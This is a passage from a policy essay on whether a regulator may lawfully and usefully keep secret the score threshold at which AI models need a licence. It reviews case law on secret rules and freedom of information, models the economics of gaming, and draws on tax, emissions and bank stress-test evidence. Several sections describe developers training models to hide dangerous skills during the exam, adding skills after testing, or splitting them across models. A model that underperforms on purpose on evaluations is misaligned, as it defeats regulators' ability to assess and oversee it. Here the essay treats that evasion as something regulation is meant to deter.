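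British courts have intervened most firmly when officials secretly follow a rule that contradicts the published one. From at least 1991, the Home Office's published policy was to release foreign prisoners awaiting deportation unless there was good reason to detain them. After bad publicity in April 2006, the Home Secretary adopted an unpublished policy that ruled out almost all releases, and officials applied it until September 2008. Walumba Lumba, a Congolese citizen who had finished a prison sentence for wounding, spent almost 56 months in detention.

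In the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), the justices agreed that the government may not lawfully keep an unpublished policy that is inconsistent with its published one. They also found, by six to three, that the Home Secretary had falsely imprisoned Lumba and another man, Kadian Mighty. The two men received nominal damages of £1 because the majority accepted that officials could and would have detained them lawfully anyway. The ruling did not depend on human rights law, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy was “serious abuse of power”* (2011) points out, so its reasoning can apply to other uses of government power.

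Law Gazette's *Damages* reports that under Lumba no general rule requires ministers to publish their policies, but officials must publish what a person needs to know to make informed representations before they decide his case. Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, accepted that there could be compelling reasons, such as national security, not to publish some policies. A regulator that kept T wholly secret would not be contradicting a published threshold, but it might still breach the duty to let people argue their case, since a developer can hardly argue that its model falls below a number it doesn't know.

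The Home Office has since lost other cases of this kind. Mondaq's *What's going on behind the scenes* describes an Albanian victim of modern slavery who was eligible for leave to remain under the published policy, as the courts had interpreted it, while officials applied an unpublished one. JURIST's *UK High Court finds Home Office operated ‘secret policy’* (2024) quotes the judge's finding that the circumstances strongly supported the claim that officials had offered leave "precisely to keep the policy secret". Garden Court Chambers' *Upper Tribunal finds Home Office unlawfully operated secret policy* (July 2026) reports another defeat, over an unpublished practice of giving recognised victims only 12 months' permission to stay.

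### Could the party have known?

In American law, fair notice means that officials may penalise a party only if it could have known beforehand what the law required. The requirement comes from the due process clause and is strictest in criminal law. Manes concludes that the government cannot prosecute anyone for breaking a secret law. Courts usually require less notice when the consequence is a fine or a refusal.

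*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) is the leading case on companies. General Electric drained old transformers containing PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, and rinsed them with a solvent. It then distilled the contaminated solvent, burned the PCBs and reused the rest, instead of burning it all. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its regulations as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted that reading as permissible but cancelled the fine. It asked whether a company that read the regulations and the agency's other public statements in good faith could have identified the required standard with "ascertainable certainty". General Electric could not have, partly because the EPA's own regional offices had disagreed about what the regulations meant.

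So an agency may be right about the law and still be unable to punish a company for what it did before it could have known what the law required. But the agency does not have to tell anyone else. Manes notes that a private warning to the company before enforcement usually satisfies the Constitution. The imaginary regulator could therefore tell each developer the value of T in confidence and later fine any that released a model above it without a licence. Celano denied that law sent out in sealed envelopes is public, but an American court would probably accept it as fair notice.

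The Supreme Court applied the fair notice doctrine to a change of policy in *FCC v. Fox* (2012). For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not treated an isolated swear word as indecent. In 2004 it announced that even one could break the rules, and then applied the new approach to programmes broadcast in 2002 and 2003. ABC and its affiliated stations faced fines of about $1.24 million over a police drama that showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. The Court set aside the FCC's orders because the broadcasters had lacked fair notice when the programmes aired. It explained that regulated parties need to know what the law requires so they can act accordingly, and that clear rules also keep officials from enforcing the law arbitrarily.

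The government argued that Fox had no due process complaint because the FCC had not fined it. The Court disagreed, because the law allowed the FCC to hold the finding against Fox in later proceedings and the finding could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. This helps a developer that faces a consequence short of a fine, such as an official finding that it released a dangerous model.

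A fair notice objection is of little use against a regulator that only blocks models before their release. Such a regulator is not penalising anyone for past conduct, and its message that a model needs a licence is itself a kind of notice.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and all the EU's member states, generally requires a state that restricts a Convention right to do so under "law". In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a rule counts as law only if it is adequately accessible and precise enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, the consequences of their actions. This test applies only when a Convention right is at stake, but those rights include the right to property, which both companies and individuals can invoke.

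The European Court of Human Rights requires less foreseeability when the state acts covertly. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), it held that a person need not be able to predict when the police will tap his telephone so that he can change his behaviour, but the law must still make clear enough when they may do so. Britain lost *Liberty v. United Kingdom* (2008) because the public could not see the arrangements for choosing which intercepted messages officials would examine. The court noted that the government had since published extracts from a code of practice on interception, which suggested that a state could disclose some details without compromising national security.

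On this reasoning, a regulator could hide when it will test a model and probably which questions it will ask. It would find a secret threshold T harder to defend, at least if a Convention right is at stake, because even with expert legal advice a developer could not know whether a score of 69 would keep its model off the market.

### Does a statute authorise the secrecy?

Legislatures sometimes let officials withhold a particular kind of standard. In 1981, Congress added such a provision to section 6103(b)(2) of the US tax code. Under it, no law requires the tax service to disclose its standards for selecting tax returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

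Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code forbids publishing details of the automated systems that select tax cases for closer checks if publication could endanger the uniform and lawful application of tax law. But the conditions for using these systems are public, because the section itself states them. Officials must check a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases, examine the cases the system selects, and be able to choose others themselves. They must also regularly review whether the system is achieving its purpose.

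Both tax provisions protect from disclosure the rules for choosing whom to check. The rules on how much tax people owe remain public, so an honest taxpayer can comply without knowing what might trigger an audit. These laws are therefore poor precedents for hiding T, because T determines what a developer has to do. They would be better precedents for hiding how the regulator chooses developers to inspect.

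The secrecy in Gilmore's case rested on a much broader statute. Congress had instructed the transport security agency to prohibit the disclosure of security information if the agency decided that disclosure would harm transportation security, and this instruction overrode FOIA. Wording this broad can cover a rule for passengers as well as operational details such as the position of a camera.

In Heinrich's case, the European Court of Justice held the Commission to a narrower statute. The parent regulation allowed secrecy for performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment, detailed procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exemption from security measures. At the hearing, the Commission conceded that a list of prohibited articles did not fit any of these categories. It had also contradicted itself by declaring in a published regulation that the public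 needed a list to consult.

The equipment category is the closest to a secret product threshold. A manufacturer might need to know how well a baggage scanner must detect explosives, but a bomber could use the same figure. The regulation therefore let national authorities share the secret measures with interested parties on a "need-to-know" basis. A legislature could write a similar clause for T that gives the number to developers but withholds it from the public.

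Manes would like American courts to adopt a "clear statement rule", allowing secret law only if Congress had plainly authorised it. Members of Congress who supported secret law would then have to defend the secrecy in public. But he finds that in practice the courts have effectively endorsed secret law.

### Can anyone get the number by asking?

A developer, a rival or a journalist can also request the document that contains T under FOIA. The Act presumes that agency records are open, so the regulator needs an exemption to refuse.

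Courts have long read FOIA as forbidding secret law. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court interpreted Exemption 5, which protects internal advice among other things. It said agencies may withhold advice that officials receive before a decision, but must disclose their "working law", the rules and interpretations they actually apply. A staff memo proposing to set T at 70 is advice, but once the regulator adopts that figure and decides cases by it, T is working law and Exemption 5 no longer protects it.

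Agencies that feared cheating used to rely on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms* (1981), the appeals court in Washington extended it to a manual that trained agents in surveillance. The judges allowed agencies to withhold predominantly internal documents if disclosure would significantly risk circumvention of the law. But they did not mean to protect secret law. They noted that the manual did not set standards for deciding whether to act against members of the public, but T is such a standard.

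The Supreme Court ended this use of Exemption 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner had asked for data and maps about the dangers of an explosion at a naval weapons store near his home in Washington State. Eight of the nine justices held that "personnel" rules concern employment matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, so the exemption did not cover the data and maps. They recognised that the Navy might have good reasons for withholding them, but said it should look to other exemptions, classify the information or ask Congress to act.

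For unclassified enforcement criteria, agencies now rely mainly on Exemption 7(E). It lets them withhold records compiled for law enforcement purposes that would reveal techniques or procedures for investigations or prosecutions. They can also withhold investigation or prosecution guidelines if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". Courts disagree about whether an agency must show this risk for techniques as well as guidelines, but the standard is low where they require it. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a law firm requested the IRS's guidelines for settling disputes over a type of tax shelter. The appeals court in Washington let the IRS withhold them because people who knew what it would settle for could work out whether cheating was worth the risk. The IRS did not have to prove that anyone would actually cheat.

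A licensing threshold probably does not belong in this exemption. Guidelines for an investigation help officials find people who are breaking some other rule, whereas T is part of the rule itself. A developer that builds a weaker model to stay below T is complying with the law. The regulator could reply that some developers would instead game the exam, which would be circumvention in the ordinary sense, but it would have to explain how knowing T helps them do it.

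Classifying the threshold T would give the regulator a much stronger defence under FOIA's Exemption 1. Judges can check whether officials classified T properly, but they usually defer to the government's predictions of harm. Lawfully withholding T under FOIA would not entitle the regulator to fine a developer that could not have known the number, because penalties must still satisfy due process.

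### What each system forbids and permits

| System | Forbids | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| US duties to publish | Applying a rule that the agency had to publish to a party without notice of its terms, if this caused harm the party could have avoided | Unpublished presidential directives, and agency rules that are properly classified or otherwise exempt |
| US fair notice | Prosecution under a secret law, and penalties for conduct that a company could not have known was forbidden | Private warnings instead of publication, and restrictions like Gilmore's if staff explain how to comply |
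| US freedom of information law | Withholding working law as internal advice, or unclassified rules merely because they are internal and open to misuse | Withholding properly classified material, some enforcement guidelines, and standards that a statute protects, such as those for tax audits |
| EU law | Enforcing an unpublished regulation against individuals | Secrecy for technical and security measures that legislation names, if they place no obligations on individuals |
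| UK public law | A secret policy that contradicts the published one, and withholding what people need to argue their case | Unpublished policies where there is a compelling reason, such as national security |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Restricting a Convention right under a rule that people cannot find or whose effects they cannot foresee | Secrecy about when officials will use covert powers and against whom |
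| German tax law | Publishing details of audit-selection systems where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation | Secret selection criteria, subject to random checks, human examination and regular review |

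## Working out whether secrecy would prevent gaming

Officials who withhold a threshold usually argue that companies would use the number to cheat. A small calculation shows that secrecy can end gaming in one case but lead companies with harmless products to start gaming in another.

### A calculation with one hidden number

Suppose that T, the licensing threshold in the exam for AI models, is 60, and that models become dangerous at 60. A developer can mask a skill by training its model to hide that skill in the exam. Masking costs the developer 1 unit, say a million dollars, for each point it takes off the model's score. Scores can be fractional.

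Suppose T is public and set at 60, masking costs a developer 1 unit per point, and escaping the licence is worth 5 units. The developer will mask a model that scores 63, which has to lose just over 3 points, but not one that scores 66, which has to lose just over 6. Models that score from 60 to 65 therefore escape the licence, although they are as dangerous as before.

Now suppose the regulator hides T, and developers think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 55 and 65. Within that range, masking one point raises the chance of avoiding the licence by only one in ten, so the expected gain is a tenth of 5, or 0.5. Masking the point still costs 1, so nobody masks, and every model that scores 60 or more needs a licence.

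The result changes if the value of escape rises to 15. A developer then gains 1.5 and still loses 1 for each point it masks within the range, so if it masks at all, it will go down to 55, where it is sure to escape. A model that scores 70 must lose 15 points to get there, which uses up the whole gain. Developers therefore mask models that score between 55 and 70.

| Value of escape | Models that mask if T is public at 60 | Models that mask if T is hidden between 55 and 65 |
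|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 to 65 | None |
| 15 | 60 to 75 | 55 to 70 |

When escaping the licence requirement is worth 15, secrecy still helps, because dangerous models scoring between 70 and 75 no longer escape it. But those scoring between 60 and 70 still do, and developers of harmless models scoring between 55 and 60 now spend money lowering scores that were already too low to require a licence.

Masking becomes worthwhile when escape is worth more than 10, which is the width of the range multiplied by the cost of a point. If escape were worth 15, the regulator could still deter masking if developers thought T might lie anywhere between 50 and 70, because each point would then gain only 0.75, less than it costs. But honest developers would have to plan around the same twenty-point uncertainty.

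The calculation also assumes that each further point of masking costs the same. Once a developer has taught a model to fail selectively, making it fail twenty more questions may cost almost nothing. Suppose masking costs a flat 3 units and escape is again worth 5. If T is public, developers mask every model that scores 60 or more. If T is hidden, a model that scores 61 has a 60 per cent chance of needing a licence, so masking saves its developer 3 units on average, which only covers the cost. Developers still mask every model that scores above 61. Hiding T prevents masking only for models that score between 60 and 61, so the regulator would do better to look for ways of detecting masking.

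### How the number leaks

Developers learn something about a hidden threshold from every decision. Suppose a developer can submit several versions of its model and knows what each scores. It first submits one that scores 60, the middle of the 10-point range in which T could lie. The regulator requires a licence, so T must be 60 or lower. The developer then submits versions that score 57.5, 58.75 and 59.375, and none of them needs a licence. After four decisions, it knows that T lies between 59.375 and 60, a range of 0.625 points.

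The deterrent disappears well before the fourth answer. One answer narrows the range to five points, where masking breaks even if escape is worth 5 units. After the second answer, each point of masking gains 2 units and loses 1.

A regulator can limit how often each developer submits, but developers can also study what happens to their competitors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Germany, where the OpenSCHUFA project asked the public to donate data to help reverse-engineer a secret credit-scoring algorithm. The threshold leaks more slowly when the questions are secret too, because a developer that doesn't know its own score learns less from passing or failing.

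Officials can also narrow the range themselves. *Bayesian Strategic Classification (2024)* studies people who share a starting belief about a rule and update it when the decision-maker truthfully releases partial information. In the exam example, a regulator might announce that T is between 58 and 62 to help honest developers plan. If escape is worth 5, the announcement raises the gain from each point of masking from 0.5 to 1.25, which makes masking worthwhile again.

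### Announcing where the police are

Economists have studied a similar choice in policing. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the example of speeding drivers to work out when teachers should announce what an exam will cover.

Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth 1 unit a mile to a driver. If the fine is 20 units a mile and drivers don't know where the police are, speeding would bring an average fine of 2 units a mile, so nobody speeds. If the fine is 5, the average is 0.5, and everybody speeds. The police would then do better to announce where they are, because drivers would slow down on those 10 miles.

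Lazear concluded that students who find learning difficult should be told exactly what the test requires. Otherwise they may make no effort at all, like drivers facing a small fine. Students who learn easily may revise the whole syllabus if the questions are secret.

Lazear's drivers know the speed limit, so the argument gives no reason to hide T. It does support keeping the exam questions secret, at least when the penalty is severe. If the penalty is weak, a regulator that can test only a few dangerous skills may do better to announce which ones, so that developers remove at least those.

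### Secret stress tests for banks

The most developed argument for regulatory secrecy concerns stress tests, in which regulators estimate how a bank would fare in a financial crisis. Leitner and Williams (2020) asked in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* whether regulators should show banks the formulas they use. The US Federal Reserve disclosed its formulas only in part.

In their analysis, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how well the risky asset would hold up in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank prefers the risky asset regardless, but society is better off only if that asset would hold up reasonably well. The bank always passes if it chooses the safe asset, but if it chooses the risky one, it passes only if the regulator's estimate reaches a pass mark. If it fails, it must give up the risky asset and bear an additional cost.

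If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough, even if it knows the estimate is wrong. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to predict the result from what it knows about the asset. A bank that knows the asset is bad expects to fail, so it is less likely to buy it.

Fear of failure can also make banks too cautious. If passing with the risky asset is worth 2 units and failing costs 1, the bank will buy it when the chance of passing is at least one in three. If failing costs 8, the bank needs a chance of at least 80 per cent, so it will reject a sound asset that has a 70 per cent chance of passing. The regulator can correct this by lowering the pass mark. Leitner and Williams proved that if the regulator can set the mark freely, keeping the estimate secret is always better than revealing it in full.

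Secrecy can work less well than disclosure if the pass mark is fixed and banks are already too cautious. The same can happen if one mark applies to very different banks, because a mark low enough to reassure a nervous bank may not restrain a reckless one. With a fixed mark, Leitner and Williams also found examples in which disclosure was better because the regulator's estimate was so accurate that the regulator had little need for the bank's knowledge.

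Partial disclosure is sometimes better than complete secrecy, even when the regulator chooses the mark. The regulator can tell a bank when the estimate is comfortably above the mark and otherwise say nothing, which the bank then takes as a warning. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Leitner and Williams note that some disclosure may be best if banks have a high appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little damage.

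In this analysis the bank always knows the pass mark, so for the AI exam the analysis supports a public T and a secret test. It also depends on the regulated party knowing more than the regulator about the danger. A developer that does not know whether its model can attack networks has no such knowledge to act on, however much it fears the exam.

### Publishing a threshold that allows for gaming

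Strategic classification is a branch of computer science that studies how to sort people or products correctly when people can change what the decision-maker measures. Researchers often assume that everyone knows the rule, and choose one that gives good results anyway.

The regulator could do this by publishing a threshold of 55 instead of 60. If avoiding the licence is worth 5 units, developers of models between 55 and 60 will lower their scores to avoid it. For developers of models above 60, lowering the score enough would cost more than it gains. Only the dangerous models then need licences, as the regulator wanted, but developers of harmless models bear costs of up to 5 units each. If avoiding the licence is worth 15, the public threshold has to be 45, and many more developers of harmless models bear a cost. The regulator also has to know roughly how much masking costs developers and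 how much they gain from it.

Ghalme and colleagues examined what happens when an organisation keeps a rule of this kind secret. Suppose the regulator sets T at 55 and developers guess 58. The developer of a harmless model that scores 59 lowers its score to just under 58, and the developer of one that scores 56 does nothing. Both models still score above 55, so both need a licence. Because the guess is three points too high, every model between 55 and 60 gets the wrong result.

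Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. Secrecy is certain to raise the error rate if it changes the results for a share of people more than twice as large as the open rule's error rate. Suppose an open rule gives the wrong result for 5 per cent of applicants, and secrecy changes the results for 12 per cent. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

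They tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants guessed the lender's rule from other people's results, then adjusted details such as the amount they wanted to borrow. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. When applicants had little information, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule. One simulated applicant would have received a loan on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and lost the loan.

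These results do not show that secrecy always makes decisions worse. The applicants' reactions were simulated, and the lender chose its rule as if everyone knew it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, and showed that a lender able to predict applicants' guesses about its rule could allow for them.

The price of opacity also gives every error equal weight. In this analysis, secrecy changes results only by refusing people whom an open rule would have approved. A regulator that fears one dangerous release more than ten needless licences might accept those refusals, but it should justify the choice on grounds of caution rather than accuracy.

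When a rule is revised repeatedly, people may also respond to old versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification? (2025)* examines people who cannot see the current rule and rely on a weighted average of past ones. In that setting, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes, by a factor that grows as people give more weight to the past. A regulator that changed T every year without announcing it could face the same problem.

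*When Disclosure Is Compulsory (2026)* cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that a firm often gains by disclosing its algorithm to people who will respond strategically, but that the people it judges do not necessarily gain.

### Publishing a range

A regulator can also publish a range and keep the exact threshold secret. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that people prepare for the strictest threshold in such a range and make a change only if it guarantees success.

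A developer this cautious would treat a range of 55 to 65 as a threshold of 55. If escape is worth 5, it would mask a harmless model that scores 58, which the developers in the earlier calculation would not do because they went by averages. It would not mask a dangerous model that scores 62, because getting down to 55 would cost more than escape is worth. The regulator would get the same result by publishing a threshold of 55, and the developers of harmless models would spend the same amount on masking.

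Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding a cut-off within a range can discourage gaming but cannot raise the best achievable accuracy above what it would be if nobody gamed. Hiding the cut-off may still help a regulator whose rule is less accurate than that.

Uncertainty about how the exam combines different skills can achieve more. In one artificial dataset, a single published rule designed to withstand gaming was right 88.4 per cent of the time. Announcing two possible rules and secretly choosing one raised this to 94.5 per cent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2. Across Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulations, limited ambiguity generally worked better than the maximum. A regulator could copy this by publishing three marking schemes without revealing which it will use, while keeping T public.

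### Separating gaming from compliance

The calculation assumed that developers lower a model's score only by masking the dangerous skill. But they can also lower it by removing the skill, and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose removal costs 1 unit per point and avoiding the licence is worth 5 units. If the threshold T is public at 60, developers of models scoring between 60 and 65 will remove enough of the skill to avoid the licence. If the regulator reveals only that T is between 55 and 65, they will leave the skill in place. Secrecy can therefore prevent developers from making their models safer for the same reason that it prevents masking.

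*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes gaming as a series of moves and countermoves between people and the systems used to judge them. These systems rely on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for qualities that are hard to observe, as the exam score is for danger. Bambauer and Zarsky found little legal theory about when people should be free to exploit a proxy, and proposed judging gaming by its effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy.

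In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), they define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a favourable decision than they are. This definition excludes people who become more eligible or correct the system's mistake.

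By this definition, a developer is gaming if it masks a skill or submits an early version of the model and adds the skill after the exam. It is also gaming if it splits the skill between two models that each score below T but are easy for customers to use together. Hiding T does little against a developer that adds the skill later, since the early version may score far below any plausible threshold. Retesting the released model would be more useful.

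A developer that removes a dangerous skill from its model is complying. If the exam wrongly scores answers about routine network maintenance as attacks, a developer that trains its model to phrase those answers more clearly is correcting an error. Removing only the skills on the exam is harder to classify. It makes the public safer if the exam covers the most dangerous skills, but it is closer to gaming if the regulator chose the skills it tests because they were easy to test.

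Officials may also have their own reasons to blur these distinctions. New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers, and Cofone and Strandburg report that officials have defended keeping the process secret partly by saying that parents would game it. But parents can hardly change a random number. Cofone and Strandburg think nobody should accept such claims without scrutiny, because secrecy can also hide bias or poor work.

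Secrecy can even create opportunities for gaming. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) imagines an environmental initiative that keeps its corporate members' names secret. A company could join to placate campaigners and then change nothing, because the public would not know about its promise and could not hold the company to it.

### What the regulator has to establish

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. The decision must rest on a proxy loose enough to exploit. The disclosed information must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worthwhile for them. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it. A regulator that withholds a threshold would need to establish the following facts.

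1. Developers can fool the exam. The regulator can hire a team to lower a model's score, and then check by other means whether the dangerous skill is still there.

2. Masking is cheaper than removing the skill. If removal is cheaper, publishing T will mostly produce safer models.

3. The cost of masking rises with each point. If it is mainly a flat cost, hiding T will deter very few developers.

4. Escape is worth too little to justify masking under uncertainty. This depends on what the licence involves, since avoiding a week's delay is worth much less than avoiding a ban. It also varies between developers, so an average may conceal the few that have most to gain.

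5. Developers cannot guess T closely, and won't be able to after the first few decisions. The regulator can ask outside experts to estimate the number from public statements and past results. If their guesses fall within two points of one another, the secret is probably not deterring anyone.

6. Hiding T works better than a lower public threshold, secret questions or retesting. The comparison has to include harmless models whose developers pay to lower their scores or abandon a release. The regulator can publish error rates, such as the share of harmless models it restricts, because they do not tell a developer how to game the exam.

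## What happened where thresholds were published or hidden

The evidence is patchy and comes mostly from outside AI. It falls short of the ideal experiment, in which a regulator would tell half of an industry the threshold and withhold it from the other half.

### Spanish firms below six million euros

Spain's tax agency has a Large Taxpayers Unit, which monitors companies that report more than about €6 million in annual revenue. These companies face more frequent audits and have to supply more information than smaller ones. Spanish law publicly sets the exact threshold at €6,010,121.04, the value of a billion pesetas when Spain adopted the euro.

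*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) used this line to test whether firms try to avoid scrutiny. If firms didn't care about the unit, the number of firms would fall smoothly as revenue rose, with slightly fewer at €6.1 million than at €5.9 million. Economists can estimate that smooth curve from firms well away from the line, then compare it with the actual number of firms near the line. An earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, used the accounts of practically every Spanish firm from 1999 to 2007. Far more firms than expected reported revenue just below €6 million.

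In their 2013 draft *Firms’ Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculated that the marginal firm, which only just finds it worthwhile to report less, cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5 per cent. At that rate, a firm that took in €6.49 million would report €6 million. The calculation with a public T of 60 predicts this pattern.

A cluster of firms below a line doesn't prove that anyone lied. A restaurant could close for the last two weeks of December and honestly finish the year at €5.9 million. But Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found stronger clustering in sectors where sales leave more of a paper trail, and they infer that monitoring and traceable information reinforce each other. An inspector can do more with invoices that a customer has also filed than with cash, so a firm with many invoices has more to fear from the unit. That at least suggests that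 firms were avoiding the inspectors, whether by hiding sales or by turning down business.

The study can't show whether a secret line would have worked better, because Spain never had one. A secret line might not have worked, because companies above the line must file value-added tax returns every month instead of every quarter, and they can't meet a monthly deadline without knowing that it applies. Spain could more easily hide a formula for choosing whom to audit, as American and German law allow. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez instead favour monitoring smaller businesses more strictly as well. Lowering the line would probably move the cluster to the new figure, but firms could no longer avoid stricter monitoring by staying just under €6 million.

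### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen cheated on a public test of a public limit. The American limit on nitrogen oxides from a new diesel car was 0.07 grams a mile. To check it, a laboratory put the car on rollers and drove it through a fixed schedule of speeds, which required no steering.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that tracked the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully when these readings matched the laboratory emissions test, and cut them back on the road. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

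Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Their 2014 report recorded emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit from one Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times from another, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered regulators technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear that they would not approve its diesels for the next model year without an adequate explanation. The EPA's first notice of violation covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon put the worldwide figure at about 11 million.

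A secret limit would have done little to stop this. In the laboratory, the software switched the controls on and made the car about as clean as its engineers could, rather than trimming emissions to just under 0.07 grams. The car would therefore have passed most limits that regulators could plausibly have set. In the terms of the earlier calculation, masking took the same effort whatever the limit. Publishing the limit also helped to expose the fraud, because the university researchers needed a figure to compare their road measurements with.

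Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognise. A week after its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under any conditions drivers might reasonably encounter, and its officials declined to say what the tests would be. The European Union made on-road testing compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. Because road results vary more than laboratory ones, it initially let diesels emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides a kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. It published this margin and later narrowed it.

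An honest carmaker loses very little under these arrangements. It knows the limit and the ban on defeat devices, and a surprise drive around town won't cause it trouble if its cars keep their emission controls running. The scandal shows that a large company could cheat on a predictable test for about six years while the regulator had all the official results, but not how common such cheating is or how much the new tests have reduced it.

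### Taxpayers in the laboratory

Economists can randomly assign volunteers to different rules, which nobody could do with carmakers. In *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) gave volunteers income and let them decide how much of it to report. The volunteers paid tax on the income they reported and a fine on any unreported income found in a random audit. In some sessions they knew the tax rate, the fine and the chance of an audit. In others, these values could vary around the same average. In an invented example, a volunteer might face a 10 per cent chance of an audit in one session and a chance equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent in another. Keeping the average the same separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of tougher enforcement.

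Uncertainty increased compliance when the volunteers got nothing back for their taxes, but reduced it when the taxes funded something that benefited the whole group.

The reversal weakens the experiment as evidence for secrecy, because real taxes do pay for public services. People may contribute to a common pot partly because they trust the arrangement, and trust it less when its terms keep changing. Similarly, AI developers who believe that one serious accident would damage the whole industry may have some reason to support a safety regime for its own sake. A regulator that leaves them uncertain about its rules could weaken that reason while increasing their fear of penalties. This is only an analogy, since the volunteers played for small sums and had no legal advice.

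Of the three kinds of uncertainty, an uncertain tax rate most resembles a withheld threshold, because people don't know what the law requires of them. An uncertain audit rate is more like a hidden speed camera, because people know the rule but not how likely they are to be caught breaking it.

Alm, Jackson and McKee, whose 1992 experiment gives secrecy some of its best support, later ran an experiment on how news of audits affects taxpayers, including news they pass to one another (*Audit Information Dissemination, Taxpayer Communication, and Compliance*, 2004). When they published this line of work in 2009, they concluded that a tax agency would benefit from credibly announcing its audit rates in advance.

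### The Federal Reserve opens its formulas

The Federal Reserve's stress tests, used earlier to illustrate a formal model of secrecy, have since become an example of a regulator giving up secrecy. The Fed introduced the tests after the 2008 financial crisis. Each year it invents a severe recession, estimates each large bank's losses in it, and uses those estimates to set the extra capital the bank must hold, called the stress capital buffer. The banks knew the minimum capital levels and the recession scenario, but the Fed withheld many of the equations it used to estimate losses. It worried that banks would otherwise choose their holdings to suit the equations, and might all concentrate in the same assets.

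In the exam example, keeping the questions secret leaves T unchanged, but in this test the hidden equations produced a new capital requirement for each bank every year. A bank could see its requirement afterwards but had trouble predicting the next one.

Banks complained for years that their stress test results were subjective and onerous, and in 2024 their trade groups sued. The groups argued that opaque models made the results volatile and sometimes unjust (Hintze 2026). Just before the suit, the Fed had announced that it would seek public comment on its models. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, as disappointed that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

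In an October 2025 memo, Federal Reserve (2025) staff described a proposal to publish documents that would generally give each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, as well as the reasons for the choices and the alternatives. A bank with this material could come close to running the test itself. The Board also proposed to invite comments on the scenarios every year. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account.

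The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two latest results. For example, if a bank's results called for buffers of 3, 5 and 3 per cent in three successive years, its requirement would be 4 per cent in both the second and third years, instead of rising to 5 and falling back to 3 as under the old system. The Fed expects its changes to cut the year-to-year swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total capital that banks must hold.

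Bowman argued that the reform would "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework," Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*. Governor Michael Barr, who dissented, thought it would significantly weaken the test. In a statement carried in Portuguese in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, he warned against relying on a test that lacked credibility and was no longer effective for judging whether the largest banks had enough capital.

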